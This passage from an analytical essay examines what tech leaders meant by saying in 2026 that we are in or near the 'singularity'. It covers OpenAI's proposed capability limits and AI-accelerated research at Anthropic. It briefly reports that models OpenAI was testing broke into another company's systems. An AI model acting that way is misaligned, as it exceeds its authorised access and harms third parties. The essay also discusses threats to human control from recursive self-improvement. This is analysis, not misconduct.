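The comparison with the Sun is easier to check. People use roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, so Musk's figure is right by a wide margin. A full billionth would be about twice all the sunlight that reaches Earth. People would reach that level in about 335 years if energy use grew by 3 percent a year, or in about 38 years if it grew by 30 percent. By this measure, however, every society in history has been in the very early stages of the singularity. Musk would have made a testable claim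 if he had said that energy use was about to grow much faster than before.

In July he posted "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent AI advances, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This is consistent with his remark in January that we had entered it. But he pointed to something different each time, from one developer's holiday to the output of a star, and it is hard to think of an observation that would have counted against his claim.

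### Hassabis and the foothills

Hassabis ended Google's developer conference in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that Hassabis and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that he kept it because he "wanted to be authentic" about his views on AGI. As evidence, he said that AI agents were becoming useful, and that AI was starting to write code properly and was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. Google had also shown software that could build a computer operating system by itself for less than $1,000, a job that would once have taken teams of engineers months.

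In the same interview, Hassabis said that the singularity, as he interprets the word, "means the era that we're in". This is hard to reconcile with his metaphor of being in the foothills, which implies that we haven't reached the singularity yet.

Hassabis gave a clearer version later that week at Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published with a transcript. He said that in about ten years, people would look back and realize they had been standing in the foothills. He now placed the singularity in the future rather than the present, calling it "the era that we will be in" around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year.

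The Stanford version is better because it separates AGI, a technology, from the singularity, the period of human history that AGI brings about. It also makes Hassabis's claim falsifiable. If AGI doesn't arrive around 2030, or if it does and life in 2036 is much the same as before, then people in 2026 were not in the foothills of the singularity. But nobody could have checked the claim in May 2026, because most of the evidence for or against it lies in the future.

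Hassabis also expects AI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and to have it ten times as fast, over a decade instead of a century. Suppose industrialization raised incomes by 1 percent a year for a century, or about 170 percent in total. For incomes to rise ten times as much in a decade, they would have to grow about 34 percent a year, slightly above the rate that economists usually call explosive. He may not have meant this as an economic forecast, since "impact" can cover much more than income. But he did complain that economists kept asking where AI was in the GDP statistics when they should have been planning for a change on this scale.

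In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he described what was happening as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making human engineers much more productive. He said all the leading laboratories were working toward a stronger form, in which AI systems speed up their own development, but he was not claiming that an intelligence explosion had begun.

Hassabis also wasn't describing a prediction horizon. He told students at Stanford what to expect over the next ten years, and added that it was hard to predict beyond that. About six of those years come after his date for AGI, when Vinge would have expected forecasts to start failing. Hassabis also said science-fiction writers had described the era he had in mind, whereas Vinge arrived at his idea partly because writers found they couldn't describe such an era.

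Hassabis told Axios that he had used terms that were "a little bit provocative" so that governments, economists and the public would start preparing. In his sense of "singularity", they have about four years to get ready for AGI. But the word could work against his purpose, because listeners who take it in Vinge's strong sense may decide that preparation is pointless, a worry Bostrom raised in 1998.

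### Altman in July

Altman made his July remark on the podcast *Relentless*. ABC News reports that he went on to say this was the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, those conversations took place about ten years earlier and were about superintelligent AI, which none of them expected to see. So Altman probably meant that superintelligence had come within reach. He expected the result to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

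His interview and Musk's July post followed OpenAI's disclosure that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and that neither had happened.

Jackson's test is stricter than Altman's, but it measures a machine's independence rather than any of the four claims. An obedient machine could set off an intelligence explosion by designing better machines whenever people asked it to. A machine can also be independent without being intelligent. Nobody would call a computer worm a singularity, even though it spreads without permission and is hard to stop.

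Altman did not think that AGI had arrived either. In another podcast interview at about the same time, he said that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had nearly reached it, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Altman thus placed the singularity before AGI, while Hassabis expects AGI to bring about the singularity.

The order Altman describes is possible, because an AI system that was very good at AI research but mediocre at law or medicine could start a runaway before anyone had built AGI. The evidence for that would be figures on how much AI had sped up OpenAI's own research, but neither ABC News nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman gave any.

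Some of his listeners looked for evidence in the speed of new companies. The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity* describes a start-up that did a year's work in two weeks, and adds that a ten-week-old company can now build more than an older one built in a decade. Taken literally, these figures mean that work has sped up by factors of 26 and 52. Such comparisons exaggerate how much faster anyone is producing something new, because a new company can copy what an older one had to invent and has no existing customers to look after.

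### Altman in December

Altman made his December remark on *The a16z Show*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in an interview released on December 6. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that "the SF crowd", presumably San Francisco technologists, was right about being on the eve of the singularity.

Altman's main evidence was the year's progress in mathematics. In the Chinese translation of the interview, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he says it would be hard to find an expert in AI or mathematics who had expected in January what models could do by December. He admits that people at OpenAI, himself included, often guess wrong about what its newest internal models can do. Such surprises are good evidence that progress was faster than experts expected. But experts had also underestimated earlier technologies, so a year of surprises doesn't show that a singularity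 comes next.

Altman also predicted that, with enough computing power and some source of feedback, people would use the next generation of models to invent things that were impossible to invent before. His examples ranged from video games and chip designs to space elevators and nanobots. If people use those models to make a remarkable video game but not a space elevator, it will be hard to say whether the prediction came true.

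The next step he expected most resembles an intelligence explosion. Sanders reports that Altman described "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, as a button that people had not yet pushed, and said he had "not super-high" confidence that nothing would go wrong for them if they did. On this reading, "eve" fits because AI already helps with its own development but hasn't taken over the whole process.

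### Can people be in the singularity in July and on its eve in December?

Altman's December remark can be consistent with *The Gentle Singularity*, the 2025 essay in which he wrote that people were already past the event horizon. Something falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity, so people could have crossed the horizon by June 2025 and still be on the eve of the singularity in December 2026.

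The July remark doesn't fit into this order. If machine intelligence had begun to run away by July, people in December could not have been waiting for that to begin. The same problem arises if "singularity" means a limit to foresight, a merger with machines or an explosion of growth. It also arises with the weak sense, because a period of fast progress that has already started can't be due to start tomorrow. No single meaning makes both remarks true, unless the singularity began and then stopped.

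In 凤凰网's translation of a conversation of about 46 minutes, Altman describes the singularity both as approaching and as already under way. He says that people are on the eve of it, but also that the strangest part of living through it so far has been how odd time now feels, and that no other change in his life has struck him as much. He may have changed his mind in the autumn, but that would not explain why he uses both meanings in one conversation.

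On a charitable reading, the word has two meanings here, and both remarks could be true. One meaning is the present period, which Altman has been living through since at least July and in which events move disconcertingly fast. The other is a future event, probably full recursive self-improvement, which is imminent according to the December remark. But on this reading the July remark is much weaker than it sounded, because it describes how the period feels to someone who runs an AI company, and the stronger claim is still a forecast.

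### A richer world with a smaller GDP

Sanders also quotes Altman as saying in December that AI is "massively deflationary", meaning that it will lower prices so much that people will become much richer even though "GDP may go down". People who expect a growth explosion, by contrast, think GDP will rise very fast.

Suppose AI halves the price of everything people buy, and they respond by buying 50 percent more. Their total spending falls by a quarter, and so does GDP in dollars, although everyone is better off. Economists correct for this by calculating real GDP, which adjusts for changes in prices and would rise by 50 percent in this example.

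Even real GDP can fail to reflect a large gain. Altman expects AI to end the common cold. A one-dollar cure would add almost nothing to real GDP, but it would spare each patient several miserable days.

If Altman meant GDP in current dollars, his prediction is compatible with explosive growth in real output. If he meant real GDP, he was predicting that the usual statistics would not show explosive growth. Either way, he would need another measure to show that people had become as rich as he expects, and he didn't propose one. Hassabis has the opposite problem, because economists should easily detect a change with ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

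Altman was also unsure how fast the physical world would change. He expected great progress in biology and medicine in 2027, but he had no strong sense of how much waiting for experimental results would slow AI down, and experts had given him very different answers. Such delays could allow an intelligence explosion to happen without a matching explosion in the economy.

Altman and his hosts disagreed about precedents. One host said that history no longer offered any guidance, but later called the Industrial Revolution about the best analogy available. Altman preferred the Renaissance because he expected a burst of new knowledge and creativity rather than long factory shifts. If either comparison is good, people can still use their present models to understand what is coming, so the singularity that Altman and his hosts were discussing is not Vinge's.

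### A limit so that people can still predict

However, Altman addressed Vinge's concern directly when he discussed policy. He said that governments or society would need to limit how intelligent AI models become compared with people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He wants to preserve the foresight that Vinge could only hope people would lose slowly. Altman found it hard to judge whether models much more intelligent than people would do the equivalent of a hundred years' work or a thousand, and he thought that things people can't understand may also be harder to control.

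He doesn't think the limit has to be permanent. He expects people to become more intelligent because machines will explain things to them better, and perhaps also through discoveries in biology or connections between brains and computers. He is concerned with the gap between people and machines, much as Moravec was.

But even when the gap is large, people can predict some things if they know what the machines are trying to do. Limiting the gap therefore partly substitutes for that knowledge, and the less people know about the machines' goals, the smaller the gap they can safely allow.

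Altman's own long-range forecasts depend on the same knowledge. Sanders reports that Altman couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029 but was sure that people looking back from 20 or 30 years later would be amazed at how bad life is now. Someone can be confident about the distant result and unsure about the steps that lead to it, like the beginner who faces a chess champion. But Altman's confidence is justified only if the machines will work for people's benefit, and he had just said he wasn't confident they would if people started full self-improvement.

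He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed such limits six days earlier, on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes the proposal in two principles. Companies would agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

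OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these, a kind of average, is 1/4, and the perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score 1.

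The measure has real advantages. It is a single number, and it is harder to exhaust than a test with a fixed set of questions. But it is an awkward basis for a limit, for at least three reasons:

- No model can reach 1, because nobody can know for certain which word a novelist will choose next. As scores approach the lowest possible value, a small improvement in perplexity might go with a large gain in ability.
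- A company can make a system more capable without changing its perplexity, for example by giving it more time to reason or by running thousands of copies together.
- Perplexity does not show where human ability lies. Language models were better than people at guessing the next word long before anyone considered them superintelligent.

The third problem is the most serious because OpenAI wants to limit the gap between machines and people. It would be relying on a measure of how well machines predict human writing to decide when people can no longer predict the machines.

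Altman and Brockman also write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes further than Bostrom did in 1998, when he suggested that people could foresee a good deal about a world of superhuman minds if the builders gave those minds the right values.

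The two positions are compatible because people can predict an outcome without controlling it. A patient with an excellent surgeon can predict that she will recover, but she doesn't control the operation. A perfectly aligned AI that shared people's wish to stay in charge would arguably explain its plans and wait for permission, but people would be in control only if they understood the explanation well enough to refuse. If they didn't, their permission would be a formality, and Altman and Brockman would have a good reason to want a limit.

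According to Constantin, their proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke them. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind its competitors, and they say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". In December, one of the podcast's hosts asked Altman about a newer proposal from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under which companies would release each model to the public before training it further. Altman agreed with the aim but thought common limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement mattered more.

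Any such limit assumes that people can still stop. If "past the event horizon" meant in 2025 that nobody could turn back, an agreement in 2026 would come too late. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, which makes sense only if people can still choose not to build it. If they can, people had not passed a point of no return by November 2026, and Altman in 2025 and Musk in January 2026 were wrong to say they had.

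## Why do speakers change meanings?

Altman used "singularity" in two ways in one conversation in December 2026, and Musk pointed to different evidence nearly every time he used the word. We can call it a slide when a speaker changes meanings without saying so. None of the four claims implies another, so evidence for what a speaker means may not support what his listeners think he means.

### How a slide happens

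Speakers sometimes offer evidence for a weak claim as if it supported a strong one. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes more of Musk's July post: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence is true, but it doesn't show that the second is. Pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic in the 1970s, and AI can be superhuman at many things without starting a runaway or making the future impossible to foresee.

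A speaker can also use a strong word and then give it a weaker meaning when someone asks about it. According to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, Hassabis explained a few hours after his closing line about the foothills that he took "singularity" to mean the present era. He may have meant this all along, but people who heard only that line couldn't have known.

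Speakers can use a metaphor in place of a definition. "Event horizon", "foothills" and "eve" all suggest how close the singularity is, but don't define it. "The eve of the singularity", for example, is informative only to people who already agree on what a singularity would be.

Finally, a reporter may supply a meaning that the speaker never gave. The speaker may have no part in this change, and readers can't easily detect it.

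### Five reports and several definitions

Altman doesn't define the singularity in the July remarks that ABC News quotes, but the article opens by reporting that he claims AI can now improve itself. ABC published a video about the same remark that day, and its title, *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026), gives "singularity" a different meaning. The other three reports in the table are from Fortune, Newsweek and The Next Web.

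| Report | Altman's remark | What "singularity" means in the report | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, article | July | AI can improve itself, and the rapid progress may be hard to control | intelligence explosion |
| ABC News, video | July | AI surpasses human intelligence | superintelligence |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune | July | AI surpasses humans | superintelligence |
| Sanders, Newsweek | December | AI advances too fast for human control and comprehension | prediction horizon, with a loss of control |
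| Stanciuc, The Next Web | December | change outruns people's ability to follow it | prediction horizon, or the weak sense |

The singularity could arrive by one of these definitions and not the other. If AI systems surpassed people at every kind of intellectual work, but people still did all the AI research because the law required it, the singularity would have arrived by Fortune's definition but not by the one in ABC's article. If AI systems could improve themselves but were still worse than people at law, medicine and most other work, the reverse would be true.

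Whether Altman was right in July depends partly on which report we read. Axios wrote in August that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement and that people still chose the research goals. If ABC meant full self-improvement, it attributed a false claim to Altman, and the words it quotes don't show that he made it.

Fortune's article also changes what it means by "singularity" partway through. Quiroz-Gutierrez first uses the term for AI that surpasses humans. Later, she attributes to Kurzweil an unpredictable break, which is closer to Vinge's view, and contrasts it with Altman's gradual transformation. Kurzweil also expects a smooth curve, so the contrast comes mostly from the view the article attributes to him.

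Sanders handles the problem better in one respect, because he tells readers that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold or set date. That warning would be more useful next to the definition at the start of his article, which readers might otherwise take for Altman's own.

Critics also supply meanings for the term. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) reply that it has a precise meaning, combining self-improvement with unpredictability, and they credit that meaning to Vinge. Altman may well be wrong by that definition, but if he meant only that superintelligence had come within reach, they have refuted a claim he didn't make.

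As early as 2007, Yudkowsky complained about people who mixed his three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by readers who had learned of the idea from a blog post about a newspaper article and came away thinking only that some nerds expected an unspecified huge event. Reporters can't just leave the word undefined, since many readers don't know it, but they could ask the speaker what he means or report that he didn't explain.

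### Does it pay to be vague?

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term and no one else has bothered to ask. He thinks outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job.

His charge is too broad, since Hassabis has said what he means by "singularity", though not consistently, and in January Musk described a point of no return at which AI surpasses human intelligence. The charge fits Altman better, because he used the word in the title of his 2025 essay but, as Marcus points out, never defined it there.

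Vagueness can certainly be useful. In *Ambiguity as strategy in organizational communication* (1984), Eric Eisenberg argued that people in organizations often communicate effectively without being clear. He gave three reasons:

1. People with different goals can unite behind the same statement. An investor who wants growth, a biologist who wants cures and an engineer who wants to build superintelligence can all be excited to hear that the singularity is near.
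2. An organization can change course more easily. A company that promised "the singularity" can move from chatbots to robots without breaking its promise.
3. Ambiguity strengthens what people already think of the speaker, which helps to preserve privileged positions. Someone who admires Altman can choose the most impressive reading of his words that still seems true.

Eisenberg did not apply his argument to AI himself, and it doesn't show that any AI executive is vague on purpose. Vagueness also isn't always an advantage. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) write that some researchers see ambiguity about goals as a resource, while others see it as a persistent problem that organizations struggle to fix because nobody knows exactly what needs fixing.

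*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI terms that have both a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one, such as "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent". A company can benefit from the everyday meaning, then retreat to the technical one when someone objects. For example, it can advertise an "agent" that plans and decides, but tell a critic that the word only means a program that calls a language model in a loop.

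"Singularity" fits this pattern imperfectly because it has no single technical meaning in AI. A speaker who is challenged can retreat only to a weaker meaning, such as "the era that we're in", which critics cannot test.

LaCroix and colleagues also say that their word "strategic" doesn't imply an intention to deceive. They describe foreseeable effects and the incentives that reward ambiguous language. An executive might sincerely believe what he says, and investors and reporters might still give more attention to companies whose leaders talk this way. Vague talk would then be common even if nobody had planned it.

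Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about a distant, undefined future can hold attention and investment for a long time because nobody can check them in the present. A narrowly defined product can be checked, so a new insulin that doesn't lower blood sugar has failed. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much investment vagueness attracts. Its argument also doesn't apply as it stands to claims that the singularity has already begun, which people could check now if the speaker said what to look for.

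*Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that people can exploit ambiguity about AGI for various purposes, and notes that Altman increasingly prefers to talk about superintelligence. Companies sometimes change a goal when they are about to miss it, but they also do so when they are about to reach it. Altman's change of term fits either explanation, though he said in July that AGI was very close.

### The timing of Musk's claims

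Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will 'make AGI' after years of wrong AI predictions* makes the most specific case that a speaker's interests explain what he says. In 2024 Musk predicted AGI by 2025, and when it didn't arrive he moved the date to 2026. That year he announced that we had entered the singularity. Tesla had delivered 9 percent fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, and its revenue had fallen by about 3 percent, the first annual fall in its history, yet the stock market valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Electrek says this valuation depends entirely on investors seeing Tesla as an AI and robotics company, and infers that Musk is trying to associate Tesla with the AI boom.

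Musk clearly has an interest in being believed, but the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the same article, Musk was already claiming in 2023 that Tesla's cars had "a mind", a year before deliveries began to fall. Marcus traces Musk's talk of the singularity back to 2017. If Musk makes such claims whether or not sales are falling, falling sales don't explain them.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than thoughtful attempts to discuss the future. But the column acknowledges that he may believe them, and its evidence is mostly about how they sound.

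Altman also says some things that are awkward for a salesman. In December he doubted that full self-improvement would go well for people and called for limits on it. Stanciuc reports that Altman reached this conclusion with regret, as someone who naturally favors faster technology. A cynic could reply that warnings advertise how powerful the product is, and that common limits would bind OpenAI's competitors too. But if both boasts and warnings count as evidence of self-interest, almost anything Altman says would confirm the theory that he is acting from it.

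### A change with no first day

A more charitable explanation is that the singularity, if there is one, is gradual and has no agreed start date. Children become adults gradually too, so two honest people can disagree about whether a particular 17-year-old is an adult. Similarly, if AI's share of the work in AI research rose steadily from 10 percent to 90 percent over three years, people could reasonably disagree about when AI had "taken over" the research.

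If the singularity has no sharp boundary, people near it may keep thinking they have just reached it. This would explain some of the disagreement about dates, and why Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) described Silicon Valley as obsessed with the idea three years before Altman's remarks.

But a blurred boundary doesn't explain a change of subject. People who disagree about whether a teenager is an adult are still talking about his maturity, not his height, but Musk moved from programming speed to the power of the Sun. A blurred boundary also doesn't explain why Altman put us in the singularity in July but only on its eve in December. As AI improved, an honest but uncertain speaker would make those remarks in the opposite order.

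People can also deal with a blurred boundary by choosing a threshold. Many countries set the age of adulthood at 18, although the brain doesn't change abruptly at that age. Kurzweil similarly chose a billionfold expansion of intelligence as his threshold. The choice was arbitrary, but it let readers know what he was predicting.

### Has the word become weaker?

The third explanation is that ordinary usage has changed. "Decimate" once meant to kill one person in ten. It now usually means to destroy most of something, and people who use it that way aren't being evasive.

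There is some evidence that "singularity" has changed in a similar way. The futurist David Wood writes in a chapter called *What is the Singularity?* that Singularity University, which has offered courses since 2008, uses the word more or less for the disruption when a fast-improving technology overtakes an older one, as digital photography overtook film. In that sense, there have been many singularities. LessWrong also gives a range of meanings, from "a period of rapid change" to the creation of intelligence greater than human.

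Speakers can easily slide between meanings because the weak sense of "singularity" seems to have joined the strong ones instead of replacing them. Most of the reports in the table define the singularity as something much bigger than very fast progress in AI, so a speaker can use the word in its weak sense and be heard in a strong one. If everyone used the weak sense, listeners would take Altman's July remark to mean only that AI was progressing very fast.

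### What would tell the explanations apart?

The three explanations can all be partly true, but they lead us to expect different things.

If speakers are vague because it serves their interests, their meaning should depend on the audience. They might make strong claims on stage but weaker ones in documents where a false statement could bring a lawsuit. Private messages would be even better evidence, especially if they showed executives discussing which meaning investors would hear. We could also check whether claims about the singularity become more common shortly before a company raises money, but we have only a handful of remarks by three men in one year, which is too little for that test.

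When the boundary is blurred, an honest speaker should keep using the same measure, such as the share of AI research that AI does. He should also be able to describe a clear case in which the singularity has not begun. It would be useful to ask any of these executives what they would have expected to see this year if we were not in the singularity.

Researchers could test whether the word's meaning has weakened by asking a sample of people what they would conclude from "We are in the singularity". The remark would mislead few people if most concluded only that AI was improving quickly, but it would mislead many if they concluded that machines were redesigning themselves, whatever the speaker intended. Researchers could also check whether people with no financial interest in AI use the word as loosely as executives do.

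The public evidence doesn't settle why the three men change meanings, and it doesn't show that any of them set out to mislead anyone. Some of the vagueness may just be how people talk on podcasts. "We're now, like, in the singularity" sounds improvised. Hassabis did plan his line, but he said he wanted to provoke people into preparing for AGI, which would explain why he chose a strong word but not why he would change its meaning.

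### Doing without the word

Others have discussed the same possibilities more clearly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that the word "singularity" "has been used confusedly in many disparate senses" and had picked up an aura of techno-utopianism. He used more precise terms instead. His subject was the intelligence explosion, and he told readers the book was not about exponential growth or "technological acceleration".

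This let him treat the economic claim separately. He noted that if Hanson's pattern of past growth continued, the economy might next start doubling about every two weeks. But he added that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously didn't need to rest on such extrapolations.

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that supported Yudkowsky's work, gave up the word in January 2013 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and that it had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two brands. It didn't complain that the word was unclear, so the change is a weak example of a speaker dropping the word because of its meaning. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* did make that complaint, and welcomed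 the new name because "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning". The institute still stated its mission easily without the word, saying it wanted to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei defined "the Singularity" as the idea that AI would transform the world within seconds or days by solving every scientific and engineering problem almost at once. He defined it in order to reject it, objecting that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, however intelligent the designers are.

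Amodei also disliked the term "AGI", which he found imprecise and burdened with hype. He wrote about "powerful AI" instead and listed what he meant by it. It would be more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. On its own, "powerful AI" is no clearer than "AGI", but the list lets readers check whether such a system exists.

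Amodei's rejection of the singularity is easy to misreport. He rejected a much stricter sense of the term than Good's, which sets no speed. In a footnote, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help to create even more powerful AI, though he expected limits other than intelligence to weaken the effect. A headline saying that he had dismissed recursive self-improvement would therefore be another shift in meaning. By August 2026, according to Axios, he preferred to speak of "the AI exponential", which specifies a kind of growth but not what is growing.

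Altman also had a clearer term available, "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), which he used in the same December interview where he spoke of the eve of the singularity. If he had said "We are close to full recursive self-improvement", listeners could have asked how close, and what AI still couldn't do.

### Too much alarm, or too little

People who hear a stronger claim than the speaker meant may become too alarmed. Someone who read only the start of ABC's article might think that AI had begun to redesign itself and was slipping out of control. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the commentator Szczerba separates the meanings more carefully. He grants that a "gentler singularity" may be under way, but sees no evidence of a runaway beyond human control or a point of no return.

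The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. People who hear every few years that the singularity has arrived, but notice little change in their own lives, may decide that a singularity is harmless or that warnings about it should be ignored. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei worried that an excessively "sci-fi" tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously. Marcus tells his readers not to take the executives seriously, and they could easily remember that but forget his warning that a future superintelligence could be out of control unless AI safety improves a great deal.

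Arguments about the word can also distract from events that matter under any definition, such as the break-in by OpenAI's models that came to light days before Altman's July remark. Brian Jackson, the analyst who denied that the break-in was a singularity, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that governing the technology properly and staying in control of it were more important.

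## By each meaning, has a singularity arrived by December 2026?

Whatever Altman, Musk and Hassabis meant, we can test each of the four claims against events. The table gives a test for each claim and a verdict as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Test | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI progress keeps speeding up because AI does the research, even without more people or chips | AI is speeding up research, but nobody has shown a runaway | moderate |
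| Prediction horizon | forecasts fail in ways that forecasters can't correct | no | fairly high for the next year or so, low beyond that |
| Merger | people with brain implants think much better than people without them | no | very high |
| Hyperbolic growth | the world economy's growth rate keeps climbing, toward 30 percent a year | no | very high |

These verdicts hold even though AI can clearly make discoveries that the best human experts had failed to make. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

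### How much of the research does AI do?

AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the research speed-up behind that figure is much smaller, though some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if writing code then took no time, they could finish at most twice as many projects, so they would ship at most twice as much code. If they ship eight times as much, either AI is also helping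 with the other half of the work or each project now uses more code. For example, they might be testing many more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

AI is also getting better at deciding what to do next in research. Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* describes a test in which Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had gone somewhat off course. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step, and a separate judge compared the answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, a score of 50 percent doesn't mean the model's judgment equals a researcher's. The rise of 13 points in five months is more informative, since both models faced the same kind of test.

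The best measurement of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and headcount. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models, at least on well-specified tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

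That figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then.

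METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling caused by AI, but it has no special importance for an intelligence explosion. *AI is dramatically accelerating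 AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it.

### One speed-up or a series of them?

A laboratory can use AI for nearly everything and still not be in a runaway. A runaway requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next one, so the pace has to keep rising. The table compares two laboratories that each made as much progress in the past 12 months as would have taken two years at the old pace. The first then continues at its new pace, while the second doubles its pace each time it makes that much progress again.

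| Progress, in years at the old pace | Months needed if the pace stays doubled | Months needed if the pace keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| first 2 years' worth | 12 | 12 |
| next 2 | 12 | 6 |
| next 2 | 12 | 3 |
| next 2 | 12 | 1.5 |
| all 8 | 48 | 22.5 |

The two laboratories look identical after the first year, and METR had roughly a year of data. In the second laboratory, all the remaining stages, however many there are, would fit into the following year. Cotra likewise writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Without compounding, AI would be a very useful set of tools but not Good's intelligence explosion.

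Some evidence suggests that the pace will keep rising. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The speed-up also exceeded the forecast of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

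However, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, and researchers told METR they saw only "signs of life". Anthropic also did not hold its people and chips fixed. METR ruled out *faster growth* in training computing as the cause, but computing was still growing. If it had stopped growing, AI alone might not have kept up the pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that the feedback was still too weak to sustain the pace by itself.

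Good's premise that machines can help design better machines is therefore true of AI development in 2026, but his conclusion is still a forecast. If Anthropic's pace at the end of 2027 were still about twice its old pace, with inputs growing as before, the speed-up would look like a one-time gain. If it were four times the old pace, a runaway would be much more likely.

### What a two-week wait can do

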